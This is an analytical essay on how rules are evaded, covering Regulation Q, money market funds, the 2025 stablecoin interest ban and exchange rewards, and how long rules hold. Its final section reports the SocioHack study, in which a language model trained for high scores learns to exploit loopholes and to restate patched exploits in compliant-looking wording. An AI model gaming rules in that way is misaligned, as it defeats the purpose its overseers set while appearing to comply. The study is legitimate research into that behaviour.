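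Investors responded to the 2014 changes much as depositors had responded to the ceilings. Before the changes took full effect in October 2016, investors moved about $1 trillion from prime funds to funds that hold government debt, which could keep the $1 price. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors ran from prime funds again, and the Federal Reserve had to lend once more. The possibility that a fund would suspend withdrawals seems to have given them a reason to leave before its liquid assets fell far enough to trigger a suspension.

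In 2023 the SEC removed money market funds' power to suspend withdrawals in those circumstances. It also required funds to hold more liquid assets and made institutional prime funds charge departing investors a fee on days of heavy withdrawals. By then most of the money was in government funds. Total money market fund assets passed $7 trillion in 2025.

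## The ban on stablecoin interest since 2025

In July 2025, fourteen years after banks regained the right to pay interest on demand deposits, Congress banned companies that issue payment stablecoins from paying interest to holders. The House took up the GENIUS Act, which contains the ban, on 17 July (Congressional Record, 2025), and President Trump signed it the next day. Crypto exchanges now pay holders instead, and banks have spent more than a year trying to stop the exchanges from doing so. The dispute is unresolved, but it provides a present-day check on the pattern of Regulation Q.

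### What the Act bans

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The law firm Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) gives the Act's definition of a payment stablecoin. It is a digital asset designed or used for payment or settlement. Its issuer must redeem it for a fixed amount of money and must lead holders to expect a stable value. (The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and, under the Act, many stablecoin issuers.)

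The stablecoin market was worth about $300 billion in February 2026, according to *Effects of Stablecoin Yield Prohibition on Bank Lending* (2026), a White House report by the Council of Economic Advisers. Tether's coin accounted for about $185 billion and Circle's USDC for about $75 billion. Issuers must hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of coins, in cash, bank deposits, short-term Treasury debt and similar assets. These reserves earn interest.

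Suppose a customer buys $1,000 of USDC through Coinbase, a large exchange. At the end of 2025, Circle kept 12 per cent of its reserves in bank deposits and the rest in Treasury bills and repurchase agreements. At the rates the Council uses, 1.97 per cent on deposits and 3.65 per cent on the rest, $1,000 of reserves earns about $34.50 a year. Circle cannot pay any of this to the customer as interest, but it shares revenue with Coinbase, which pays "USDC Rewards" to customers who keep the coin in its wallets.

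In October 2026 those rewards reached 3.5 per cent, while the average savings account paid 0.38 per cent, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency companies can keep paying interest-like rewards, say federal bank regulators*. Coinbase is therefore passing on about as much as the reserves earn. Its revenue share covers only part of this, so it presumably funds the rest from elsewhere. Circle can pay no interest, so the rate gap is about 3.5 points, wider than the 2.64 points on savings deposits in January 1970.

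Section 4 of the Act bars only the issuer of a stablecoin from paying holders interest or yield "solely in connection with the holding, use, or retention" of the coin. It does not expressly stop an exchange from paying them, even with money that came from the issuer.

Congress knew of the gap before it passed the Act. While the bill was before the Senate, Senator John Hickenlooper submitted an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, that would have covered issuers' affiliates and barred them from paying interest "directly or indirectly". The Act kept the narrower wording. By 12 August 2025, the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, was asking Congress to extend the ban to exchanges (*Closing the Payment of Interest Loophole for Stablecoins*, 2025).

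Banks call the rewards that exchanges pay on stablecoins evasion, while the crypto industry argues that Congress banned payments only by issuers. If the industry is right, exchanges are using an exception that Congress chose to leave. Either way, the gap was easy to find, so the case is better evidence of how lawmakers write rules than of how quickly people can get around them.

The rewards probably predate the Act. The Council writes that holders "continue to earn yield", and the American Bankers Association complained in October 2026 that regulators were preserving the "status quo", but neither says when the rewards began.

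The exact date matters less than it might because the ban does not take effect until 18 January 2027. Coinbase was paying rewards by February 2026, eleven months earlier. The substitute will therefore be in place before the rule applies, as London's dollar market was before American banks needed it in 1969. The avoidance lag is zero, provided the rewards already cover enough money to count as material, but it is unclear how much of the $75 billion in USDC earns them.

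### The failed patch in Congress

Banks tried to close the gap through the CLARITY Act, a broader bill that would divide oversight of digital assets between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. The House passed it in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. In the Senate, a committee session to amend it stalled in January 2026. By March, the dispute between banks and exchanges over yield was reportedly still holding up the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Stablecoin Yield Debate* (2026).

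By May, senators had a compromise. It would bar exchanges and similar companies from paying interest-like rewards for simply holding a stablecoin but still let them reward customers for using one to make payments, according to *Prohibiting Interest and Yield on Stablecoin Balances, Sec. 404*, from Senator Lummis's office.

This line would be hard to enforce. An exchange could keep paying a reward for holding $1,000 in a wallet by also requiring one small payment a month. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Redefining What Stablecoins Are For* makes the general point that regulators would have to decide which rewards customers had earned and which were deposit interest under another name. Banks blurred a similar line in the 1970s by giving depositors free services in place of interest.

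The Senate Banking Committee approved the bill in May by 15 votes to 9, but the banks still wanted stricter wording. At the end of July, senators were considering whether and how to offer that wording on the Senate floor (Williams, 2026, *Bank-approved yield language teeters as Senate weighs CLARITY*). They never did, because a motion to begin considering the bill failed on 15 September with 49 votes for and 50 against, when it needed 60 to pass (MeriTalk, *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation*).

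Crypto Valley Journal's *Clarity Act* reports that the two main disputes were over stablecoin yield and ethics rules for officials who own digital assets. It also reports that one of the four Republicans who voted no did so to be able to call for another vote. The result therefore shows that a patch can fail because of other provisions in the same bill, not that a majority of senators wanted exchanges to keep paying rewards. The repeal of Regulation Q was also part of a larger bill, but Congress faced a court deadline on that one.

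At the start of December the bill had still not become law. Andy Barr, a supporter who had just won a Senate seat, was urging the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to model their own rules on it.

### The patch the OCC withdrew

In February 2026, the OCC proposed a rule to narrow the gap, which it could do without Congress. Paul Hastings' *OCC Proposed Rule Under the GENIUS Act* explains that the OCC would have presumed an issuer was breaking the ban if the issuer paid an affiliate or "related third party" that then paid yield to holders, though the issuer could try to prove otherwise. The presumption would probably have covered an arrangement like the one between Circle and Coinbase.

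The final rule, issued on 21 October 2026, dropped the presumption. The OCC thought it might catch some harmless arrangements and miss some harmful ones, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*. Jones Day's *OCC Finalizes Stablecoin Framework Under The GENIUS Act* (2026) reports that the OCC also considered the market too new and declined to define "interest" or "yield". The rule repeats the ban in the Act's own words.

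The OCC kept its power to act against evasion. It plans to examine yield arrangements when it reviews issuers' applications and supervises them, and expects eventually to propose a clearer rule, according to WilmerHale's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule For Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Exchanges can therefore keep paying yield, but they can't be sure that a particular arrangement is lawful. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen expected this uncertainty to last until the courts rule, and said the next president might appoint a Comptroller with a different view of what counts as evasion (The Block's *American Bankers Association accuses OCC of undermining Congress with final stablecoin rewards* (2026)).

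In November the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the credit union regulator had still only proposed rules for the issuers they supervise. By the start of December, more than sixteen months after Trump signed the Act, no federal agency or new law had closed the gap.

### How much lending is at stake

Banks warn that stablecoin rewards could draw trillions of dollars out of deposits. Banks lend out much of their deposits, while stablecoin issuers hold safe assets, so the banks expect fewer and more expensive loans. The economist Nigrinis projected in 2025 that lending could shrink by as much as $1.5 trillion if stablecoins paid competitive yields, a much larger estimate than the White House's.

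That projection depends on what happens to the money after it leaves a bank. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, the rate at which Nigrinis assumes people would give up deposits comes from a study of central bank digital currency. Money moved into such a currency leaves the commercial banks, but the Council argues that most money moved into stablecoins returns to them.

Suppose a household withdraws $1,000 from its bank and buys stablecoins. The issuer uses the money to buy a Treasury bill from a dealer, and the dealer deposits the proceeds at another bank. The first bank has lost a deposit, but total bank deposits are unchanged. Lending falls substantially only if the issuer instead keeps the money in a bank deposit that the bank cannot lend out because the bank must hold an equal amount of liquid assets in case the issuer withdraws.

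The Council uses this reasoning to estimate how much bank lending would rise if nobody could pay yield on stablecoins:

$300 billion × 0.18 × 0.12 × 0.70 × 0.46 ≈ $2.1 billion.

The Council estimates that about 18 per cent of stablecoin money, or $54 billion, would move to ordinary deposits, based on how investors in money market funds respond to interest rates. Only 12 per cent of the $54 billion had been in bank deposits that could not support loans. Banks would set aside 30 per cent of this freed money as reserves, lend less than half of the remainder and hold the rest as liquid assets. The additional lending would equal about 0.02 per cent of all bank loans.

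The Council then makes its assumptions progressively less favorable to its own conclusion. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Extra bank lending from a ban ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.1 |
| Stablecoins grow from 1.7 to 10 per cent of deposits | 11.1 |
| Holders respond more strongly to yield | 14.3 |
| All stablecoin reserves sit in deposits that banks cannot lend | 72 |
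| The Federal Reserve keeps bank reserves scarce | 531 |

The last step accounts for most of the worst case. Banks now hold far more reserves than they need, so a bank that loses deposits can usually pay them out without cutting loans. Reserves were scarce in the Regulation Q years, which is one reason the credit crunch of 1966 is a poor guide to what stablecoins would do today.

The baseline could even be too high. The OCC's final rule requires issuers to keep only 5 per cent of their reserves in deposits or other immediately available money. If they kept just that much, the same calculation would show lending rising by about $0.9 billion.

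On the Council's figures, a ban would cost stablecoin holders about $940 million a year and benefit borrowers by about $140 million. It would be worth having only if issuers kept more than about 63 per cent of their reserves in deposits that banks could not lend. (The Council's formula for this condition has its inequality sign the wrong way round, but its table of results has it right.)

Reiners and Hays (2026), in *A Model Built to Mislead*, a critique for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, object that the Council asked a narrow question. The objection has some merit because the model measures the effect of removing yield from a stablecoin market of a given size, whereas the banks fear that yield would make the market grow. The table partly addresses this concern. If stablecoins reached 10 per cent of today's deposits, they would be worth $1.7 trillion, and a ban would still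 add little lending.

A more serious weakness is that the Council holds the interest rate on bank deposits fixed. Banks that wanted to keep their depositors might have to pay them more. Raising the rate on $100 billion of savings from 0.38 to 3.5 per cent would cost banks $3.1 billion a year. Savers would gain that money, and the loss to banks could explain why they are fighting so hard over a change with little effect on total lending.

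The evidence on individual banks is mixed. A 2025 study by Tsyrennikov, which the Council cites, found no significant relationship between the growth of USDC and deposits at small local banks from 2019 to 2025. But stablecoins were small compared with deposits in those years, so an effect would have been hard to detect. Lee and Tou, whom the Council also cites, studied the 2023 banking crisis and found that banks which began processing stablecoin transactions afterwards lent a much smaller share of their assets. The Council's tracing of the money is persuasive about total lending, but a small bank is still worse off when its deposits move to a larger one.

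### How the ban differs from Regulation Q

Savers in 1970 had few good ways to earn the market rate. Now they can use a money market fund or a high-yield savings account, and in February 2026 high-yield accounts paid about as much as stablecoins. Anyone still earning 0.38 per cent has already passed up these options. Exchange rewards may reach some of these people, as stockbrokers' funds reached existing customers in 1978, but the rate gap alone overstates the incentive to switch.

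Stablecoins also have no federal deposit insurance. Money market funds grew without it, but they paid far more than insured accounts could. Savers today can earn about as much in an insured account as they can on stablecoins, so many people who hold stablecoins probably want them for something other than the return. More than 80 per cent of stablecoin transactions happen outside the United States, where people often use them to hold dollars or make payments.

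The GENIUS Act restricts banks' competitors, which makes it closer to the 1980 levy on money market funds than to Regulation Q, which capped the interest banks could pay. Banks that lose deposits to exchanges can therefore raise their own rates without waiting for Congress or a regulator.

The politics differ for the same reason. The old ceilings put large banks and thrifts on opposite sides, but banks of all sizes now have a reason to want the stablecoin ban extended. Some consumer groups agree with them because the rewards look like bank interest but lack a bank's protections. The crypto industry has so far kept the gap open, even though such a coalition might be expected to close it quickly.

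## Measuring the lags in the cycle

Households took years to get around Regulation Q in large numbers, whereas exchanges were paying stablecoin rewards before the ban on stablecoin interest took effect. To compare the two, we need for each the date when avoidance began to matter and the date when regulators dealt with it. Economists have studied this sequence of rule, avoidance and new rule since the 1970s, but they have written more about its causes than about how long each stage takes.

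### Kane's regulatory dialectic

The economist Edward Kane described the sequence in *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil*, a 1976 lecture at Ohio State University. A group that dislikes a market outcome persuades the government to impose a control, such as a price cap. People who lose money because of the control look for ways around it. Regulators notice that it no longer does what they intended and write a new one, which people then try to get around too. This sequence is called the regulatory dialectic, after Hegel's idea that a thesis provokes an antithesis and their conflict ends in a synthesis, which becomes the next thesis.

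Kane expected a control to weaken as it aged, because people find better ways around it and share them. He therefore saw little merit in price controls except as openly temporary responses to urgent problems.

Avoidance in this theory is lawful. Kane (2012), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, compares it to a child obeying the wording of a parent's rule while defeating its purpose. Parents can punish the child as if the rule had been broken, but governments mostly can't punish avoidance that way, and the people they regulate can lobby and vote.

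In a later paper, *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane (1981) assumed that bank managers on average adapt better than the agencies supervising them. He argued that when technology and markets change faster and at an uncertain pace, banks avoid rules sooner and regulators respond later, which can overwhelm traditional regulation.

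In *Regulatory Competition and the "Generic" Financial-Services Firm*, Kane (1991) points to incentives to explain why regulators would be slower. Investors can buy a badly run company and replace its managers at any time, but officials face similar pressure mainly in crises and around elections.

Kane, in *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*, gives another reason, which depends on the case. An agency wants the institutions it supervises to win business, but it also cares how they divide that business, so it acts slowly when a change would help some at the expense of others. Removing the ceilings on large certificates of deposit between 1970 and 1973 helped large banks and seemed to do thrifts little harm in the short run. Bank regulators might have liked to stop money market funds from growing, but they needed new legal powers, and the SEC, which supervised the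 funds, opposed giving bank regulators those powers.

Kane's general theory is hard to refute because he counts deregulation as a special case of reregulation, so tightening a rule and repealing it both confirm that the cycle has continued. His claim about speed is easier to test. He holds that as markets change faster, avoidance comes sooner and regulators respond later, and he would be wrong if either did not happen.

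### What sets off the search

The economist William Silber thought firms innovate when a constraint becomes more expensive to obey. Economists measure that expense as a shadow price, the extra profit a firm would earn if the limit were slightly looser. Suppose a bank can lend at 8.5 per cent but cannot attract any more deposits at the ceiling of 6 per cent. Another $1 million of deposits at 6 per cent would earn it $25,000 a year before expenses. If loans paid only 6.5 per cent, the same deposits would earn $5,000, and the bank would have much less reason to invent a way to attract them.

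Frame and White's *Empirical Studies of Financial Innovation* describes a 1977 study in which Silber and Ben-Horim tested the idea with a model of large banks from 1952 to 1972. They calculated the shadow prices of deposits, long-term debt and capital, and found that these prices rose as banks approached their regulatory limits. The increases were associated with some of the major innovations of the 1960s, including the negotiable certificate of deposit.

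If Silber was right, new products should appear when the rate gap is widening, not when obeying the rule costs little. The first money market fund could be evidence for or against him. Bruce Bent thought of it in 1969, when the gap was wide, but it opened in 1971 or 1972, when Treasury bills paid barely more than a savings account. Midland Bank's dollar deposits of 1955 fit the theory well if the constraint was the British deposit cartel, but less well if it was Regulation Q.

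Merton Miller argued in *Financial Innovation* (1986) that the main impulses to successful innovation had come from regulations and taxes, and he expected innovation to slow. Frame and White think this forecast would make sense if the 1970s and 1980s had been a burst of adjustment to new conditions, after which innovation would settle at a lower rate. On this view, new products should cluster after changes in taxes, rules or market conditions, and a burst with no such change before it would be evidence against the view.

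Regulation Q fits Silber's account better than a simple version of Miller's. The ceilings provoked little avoidance for over twenty years, and the main change in the 1960s was in the level of interest rates. Taxes do help explain why London kept its dollar business after the ceilings on large certificates ended. Mishkin (1990), in *Financial Innovation and Current Trends in U.S. Financial Markets*, describes reserve requirements as a tax on deposits, and London deposits were not subject to it.

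Few studies have tested any of this. Frame and White found only 24 empirical studies of financial innovation, and just two looked mainly at the conditions that encourage it. One was Ben-Horim and Silber's. The other, by Lerner, counted 455 financial patents between 1971 and 2000 and found a marked increase after a 1998 court decision allowed patents on business methods. The increase was a response to a legal change, but people may have been patenting things they would have invented anyway. Frame and White also point out that regulation can prevent innovation as well as provoke it, so a stricter rule need not produce more avoidance. None of these studies estimates how long a rule lasts, so we have to return to the dates to estimate it.

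### Defining the lags

The avoidance lag runs from the date a rule begins to bind until a substitute operates at a material scale. The reply lag runs from then until regulators make a change that stops or absorbs the substitute. The share of the whole period in which the rule works is

effective share = avoidance lag / (avoidance lag + reply lag).

If a substitute takes six years to reach material scale and regulators take another two to deal with it, the effective share is 6/8, or 75 per cent.

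The definition needs a material scale because one savings bank in Worcester, Massachusetts, could not defeat a national ban. Ideally the threshold would be the size at which regulators can no longer easily reverse the change. Kane argues that high volume gives users of a substitute something like squatters' rights. His example is a network of banks that split large deposits among themselves so that federal deposit insurance can cover up to $50 million for a single customer. More than 3,000 institutions had joined by the time he wrote, and he thought regulators would be reluctant to undo anything so widely used.

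Nobody can observe that point in advance, so a fixed amount is more practical. A reasonable choice is $10 billion held in the substitute. That was about 1 per cent of American savings and small time deposits in 1980, enough for regulators to notice but far too little to have drained the banks of deposits. One drawback is that inflation has made the same threshold much easier to reach today.

An effective reply removes most of the reason for using the substitute, either by making the substitute unattractive or by letting regulated firms offer the same thing. Regulators' first reply often does neither.

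### The dates and the lags

The table applies these definitions to four substitutes. For Eurodollars, the relevant amount is American banks' borrowing from their foreign branches, because this is the part of the market that replaced capped deposits.

| Substitute | Rule date | Binding date | First product | Material scale ($10 billion) | First reply | Effective reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
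| Eurodollars | 1933 | August 1966 | 1955 | May 1969 | September 1969: reserve requirement | June 1970: no ceiling on short-term large certificates |
| Money market funds | 1933 | September 1966 | 1971 or 1972 | December 1978 | March 1980: special deposit | December 1982: money market deposit accounts |
| NOW accounts | 1933 | 1966 | 1972 | By the end of 1980 | January 1974: confined to two states | March 1980: law allowing them nationwide |
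| Stablecoin rewards | July 2025 | January 2027 | By February 2026 | Unknown | None in force | None by December 2026 |

The 1966 dates are judgment calls. By August of that year, market rates were above the ceilings on both savings deposits and large certificates. In September Congress extended the ceilings to thrifts, so households could no longer escape them by moving their savings from a bank to a thrift. The ban on demand-deposit interest had no comparable turning point, because it cost depositors interest whenever market rates were above zero.

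These are the resulting lags:

| Substitute | Avoidance lag (years) | Reply lag (years) | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodollars | 2.75 | 1.1 | 72% |
| Money market funds | 12.25 | 4.0 | 75% |
| NOW accounts | At most about 14 | Unknown, probably short | Unknown, probably high |
| Stablecoin rewards | 0, if rewards cover $10 billion when the ban starts | Not yet begun | 0% on the same condition |

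The shares for Eurodollars and money market funds are similar only by coincidence, since the lags behind them are very different. Corporate treasurers moved large balances, and their banks could use a dollar market that already existed in London. Households had to wait for someone to invent money market funds, and then had to learn that the funds existed.

The Eurodollar figure also depends on what counts as an effective reply. In June 1970 the Federal Reserve suspended the ceiling only on large certificates of deposit of less than 90 days. If the effective reply was instead the May 1973 removal of the ceiling on longer certificates, the reply lag is four years and the effective share falls to 41 per cent.

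The dates for the NOW account are the hardest to establish. Mishkin traces the idea to a Massachusetts savings bank in 1970, but savings banks in the state could offer the accounts only after two years of litigation. He gives a combined total for NOW and automatic-transfer accounts of $27 billion in 1980 and $101 billion in 1982. They may have passed $10 billion before the law of March 1980 or shortly after it.

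The high effective share for NOW accounts is also misleading. Congress kept the national total small by confining the accounts to a few states, but in Massachusetts the ban no longer constrained any household willing to open one. A rule can therefore fail in one state without the national total crossing the threshold.

For stablecoins, the formula gives zero if the rewards are large enough when the ban starts, whatever regulators do later. With about $75 billion of USDC in circulation, $10 billion in balances earning rewards is quite possible.

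These lags offer only a weak test of Kane's claim about speed. As he would have predicted, the reply lag lengthened, from about one year for Eurodollars to four for money market funds. The avoidance lag also lengthened, contrary to his claim, but the customers were so different that the comparison may not mean much. The conflict between banks and thrifts, which Kane also described, is another explanation for the longer reply lag. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

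### How the starting date changes the answer

A money market fund that opened in 1971 came 38 years after the law of 1933 but only 5 years after the ceilings began to bind in 1966. Counting from 1933 overstates how long people took to find a way around the rule, because for most of that time they had no reason to look for one.

The calculation for money market funds, counting from September 1966, is

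12.25 / (12.25 + 4.00) = 0.75.

The effective share also depends on the threshold. It falls to 51 per cent with a threshold of $2 billion, which the funds had passed by December 1974, and rises to 82 per cent with one of $50 billion, which they had almost reached in January 1980. Raising the threshold always makes the rule look more effective, because the period from binding date to effective reply stays at 16.25 years while more of it counts as time when the rule was working.

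The lag could arguably be measured from a date even later than 1966. The rate gap almost closed in 1971, and by the end of 1976 the funds were paying less than a savings account. Counting those years as a success for the ceilings makes little more sense than counting 1940 as one. The gap had reopened by September 1977, and the funds reached $10 billion only 15 months later. The table gives the effective share for each combination of starting date and threshold.

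| Clock starts | $2 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1933 | 84% | 92% | 94% |
| September 1966 | 51% | 75% | 82% |
| September 1977 | 0% | 24% | 44% |

For the same rule and the same substitute, the effective share therefore ranges from 0 to 94 per cent, depending on the starting date. Each row measures a different lag, so none is simply wrong. The 1933 row includes decades in which almost nobody was under pressure to leave. The 1966 row covers the time people needed to invent a substitute, build a business around it and bring in customers, including some quiet years. By 1977 the funds already existed and held $3.3 billion, so the last row measures only how fast a finished product spread when the incentive returned.

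For a new rule, the choice between 1966 and 1977 depends on whether a substitute is already available. If one is, 15 months is a better estimate of the lag than 12 years. Stablecoin rewards are such a substitute, as Eurodollars were in 1969.

### Where the measurement fails

Three of the four rows come from one country and one period of inflation, and the same law created the restrictions in all three. These rows are not independent, because money market funds bought Eurodollar certificates and Congress allowed NOW accounts nationwide in the same act that phased out the ceilings. The four rows are therefore closer to one completed case, observed three times, and one unfinished case.

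Regulation Q is also famous because people got around it. Kane's other examples in 1976 included Prohibition, New York's rent control and the wage and price controls of 1971 to 1973, all of them notorious. Rules that people obey for decades attract few papers. Kane observed that, apart from interest-rate ceilings, the federal government had abandoned few of its financial regulations, although he thought many had become less effective. Averaging the lags from famous failures would probably underestimate the avoidance lag for an ordinary rule.

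The same problem affects the choice of substitutes, because the table includes only those that succeeded. It leaves out the Treasury bills that small savers rushed to buy in the second half of 1969, until the Treasury raised the minimum purchase in March 1970. Mishkin says bank regulators persuaded the Treasury to do this and also encouraged companies not to issue debt in small denominations. This response took less than a year and largely worked, at least until money market funds appeared, so omitting it makes regulators look slower than they were.

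Sometimes regulators do not want to close a gap. The Bank of England allowed the dollar business, and by 1978 the Federal Reserve wanted banks to borrow more in London. Congress could have extended the ban on stablecoin interest to exchanges' rewards but did not. Kane argues that lobbyists often work loopholes into a rule while it is being drafted, then treat them as entitlements. A long reply lag can therefore mean that regulators were unable to act or that they were content with the gap, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

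Regulators also tend to wait for an emergency before they reply. Kane (2011), in *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, expects avoidance to begin immediately and regulators to respond after a long delay, often in a crisis. The Penn Central bankruptcy prompted the suspension of June 1970. Congress ordered the new money market deposit accounts in 1982, when more than 250 thrifts failed, by Mishkin's count. If either crisis had come two years later, the reply lag might well have been two years longer, even though regulators could have worked just as quickly.

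Leaving unfinished cases out of the average makes the typical reply lag look too short, because only the gaps that regulators eventually dealt with are counted. The stablecoin dispute, for example, has no effective reply yet, so it has no reply lag to include. Omitting the Treasury bill episode biases the average in the opposite direction, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

The most serious problem for estimating how long a rule will hold is that the effective replies were relaxations or repeals, and none restored the original restriction. The Federal Reserve lifted a ceiling, and Congress first allowed NOW accounts everywhere and then ordered regulators to let banks compete with the funds. In Kane's terminology these are ordinary turns of the cycle, which is reasonable for a theory of how regulation evolves. But a rule gets another period of working life only if the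 cycle ends in a patch rather than a repeal. The 75 per cent for money market funds describes only the 16 years from September 1966 to December 1982, and does not mean that some later version of them would have worked three-quarters of the time.

The formula also treats a rule as fully working until the substitute reaches material scale and as useless from that day on. The ceilings did not stop working in December 1978. At the end of 1980 money market funds held about $76 billion, equal to 8 per cent of savings and small time deposits. Drechsler and colleagues argue that the ceilings kept down the return to saving until their removal, which could not have happened if everyone had escaped them when the funds reached $10 billion. (Much of the remaining money had by then moved to certificates with market-linked rates, so the old ceilings were weaker than the 8 per cent suggests.)

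A high effective share would not show that the rule achieved its purpose, either. Kane concluded that the ceilings gave savings and loans only minor and temporary help, and that federal guarantees kept the industry going.

### A ban that outlived its force

The ban on interest on business checking accounts was, on paper, by far the longest-lasting part of the old system. It stood for 78 years, from 1933 to July 2011.

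Large companies had largely escaped its effect decades earlier, because banks swept their spare cash into overnight repurchase agreements. Mishkin reports that these agreements were already drawing deposits away from mortgage lenders in the late 1970s. By 1990 he was describing the sweep as a standard service that in effect paid companies interest on money they could still use to write checks.

The repeal date overstates how long the ban worked. If sweeps reached $10 billion in early 1979, which is a guess, the ban worked for a little over 12 of the 45 years between September 1966 and its repeal, an effective share of about 28 per cent. For the other 32 years or so, Congress neither closed the gap nor repealed the ban.

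Even then, the ban still constrained small businesses to some extent. At 9 per cent, a shop with $20,000 of spare cash could earn only $5 a night from a sweep, less the bank's fee. Mishkin notes that sweeps would not have been profitable without cheap computers to process the extra transactions. As computing costs fell, smaller balances presumably became worth sweeping, and the ban in practice affected fewer and smaller companies. Small banks were defending the cheap deposits they got from customers who still could not avoid the ban.

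## How well AI systems find gaps in rules

Bruce Bent thought of the money market fund about three years after the ceilings on household savings began to bind, and the funds took another nine years to reach $10 billion. Finding the gap took up less of the avoidance lag than building a product and bringing in customers. AI systems might speed up each step, but researchers have mostly tested how well they find gaps. The best results in these tests range from 10 to 61 per cent, largely because the tasks differed.

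### The SocioHack experiment

Wei Liu and colleagues published the largest of these tests, SocioHack, in June 2026. It examined whether a language model rewarded for doing well under a set of rules would start to exploit gaps in them. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real rules on subjects such as drug patents, corporate tax and airline tickets. They left out the later amendments that had closed gaps in these real rules, and used those amendments to check the gaps the model found.

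The other 40 systems came mostly from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Twenty have a planted gap in a realistic institution. The remaining 20 use the same rules and gaps in invented settings, such as a magical academy.

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that score well. In each round, Qwen read about its role, the rules and the points available, and wrote six plans. Google's Gemini 3 Flash predicted each plan's outcome and awarded points. When a plan succeeded by exploiting a gap, Gemini wrote a patch that was added to the rules for the next round. Qwen's instructions asked for a high score and did not mention gaps.

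After ten rounds of training, or 60 plans per system, the model had recovered 61.25 per cent of the real amendments. An amendment counts as recovered if at least one plan exploited the gap it closed. Precision was 90.85 per cent, so about one in eleven exploits matched no real amendment. The table compares training with three methods that leave the model unchanged.

| Method | Real rules (% of gaps recovered) | Planted gaps, realistic (%) | Planted gaps, fictional (%) |
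|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass sampling: 60 plans, no feedback | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search: combine and rewrite the best plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Training with patches | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Most of the ability was there before training. Each real system seems to have ten amendments, which fits the percentages exactly. On that count, training recovered 196 of 320 amendments and one-pass sampling recovered 172. The difference of 24 is at the edge of what chance could produce, based on a rough calculation that treats the amendments as independent.

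The choice of model mattered about as much as training. Four other open models recovered between 46 and 52 per cent after the same training, less than Qwen3-30B recovered without any training. Among the smaller models, size didn't obviously help, since one with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did as well as one with 9 billion.

### Penalties and patches

Liu and colleagues also multiplied the scoring penalties by factors from zero to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed how many amendments the model recovered. That makes sense if the model learned to avoid outcomes that lost points, such as a suspended account. A fine for breaking a rule does little to deter someone who has found a way to comply with its wording. Real firms may be more cautious, though, because one large penalty can ruin them, while the model could always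 try again.

Limiting how widely the model explored during training made little difference either. On three systems, covering insider trading, corporate tax and bankruptcy, the most effective setting cut the share of gaps recovered from 70 to 57 per cent. Each system had ten amendments, so this was only four fewer gaps. Several other settings left recovery unchanged or raised it.

Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds on five real systems, which gave the result that matters most for estimating how long a rule will hold.

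| Rules | Different gaps found | Patches in force at the end | Round with the best score | Real amendments recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70 |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80 |

The model kept finding new gaps, at an average of a little under one every two rounds. But scores peaked early in most of the rule systems and then fell, and by the last round no plan passed the study's own check in four of the five. The patches therefore reduced what the model could gain, though they didn't stop it from finding gaps. That could be enough for a regulator, because people use a gap only when it pays more than the cost of switching. The model found 12 gaps in 100 rounds in the basketball salary cap and 65 in the airline rules, so an average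 across rules would be a poor forecast for any one of them.

Many of the patches in SocioHack ruled out the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, and later plans reused that mechanism in language that looked more compliant. The ban on stablecoin interest has a similar weakness, since it names issuers but not exchanges. However, a model wrote the SocioHack patches, and an experienced legislative drafter might have addressed the mechanism more often.

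The simulated regulator was also far quicker than any real one, responding almost immediately after every successful exploit rather than a year or more later. SocioHack shows how a rule fares under a regulator who responds instantly but often too narrowly. It is unclear how much better real regulators' patches are.

### Finding gaps or remembering them

The most serious objection to the 61.25 per cent figure is that the model had probably read about these gaps. The amendments are public, and so are years of commentary on why regulators needed them.

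For the drug-patent rules, for example, the model's first patch limited repeated delays to generic drugs, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches restricted settlements that postpone a generic drug's launch, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues say the search retraced the real history and then went beyond it. A simpler explanation is that the model's training data included this history, along with the debate over reforms that never became law.

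The planted gaps provide some evidence against this objection. The fictional systems have the same gaps as the realistic ones, yet one-pass sampling found 60.60 per cent of them in the fictional settings and 44.15 per cent in the realistic ones. If the model had relied on memorised information about real institutions, it should have done worse in the fictional settings. But GPT-5.1 built these systems around ten familiar kinds of loophole, so the gaps may be ones that any language model would readily suggest.

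The fictional systems are also the only ones where training did worse than one-pass sampling, in which the untrained model is asked 60 times. Training recovered 52.10 per cent, 8.5 points less than one-pass sampling. Liu and colleagues point out that each of these systems is built around one planted gap, so little is left to discover after the first success. That explains why training would not help, but it doesn't explain why training would do worse.

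Training did better in a separate test, in which Liu and colleagues trained the model only on the real rules and then tried it on the planted gaps. Its best version beat direct training by more than 15 points on both sets, so the model seems to have learned something it could use elsewhere. But they picked that version from several saved ones after seeing the scores, which exaggerates the gain.

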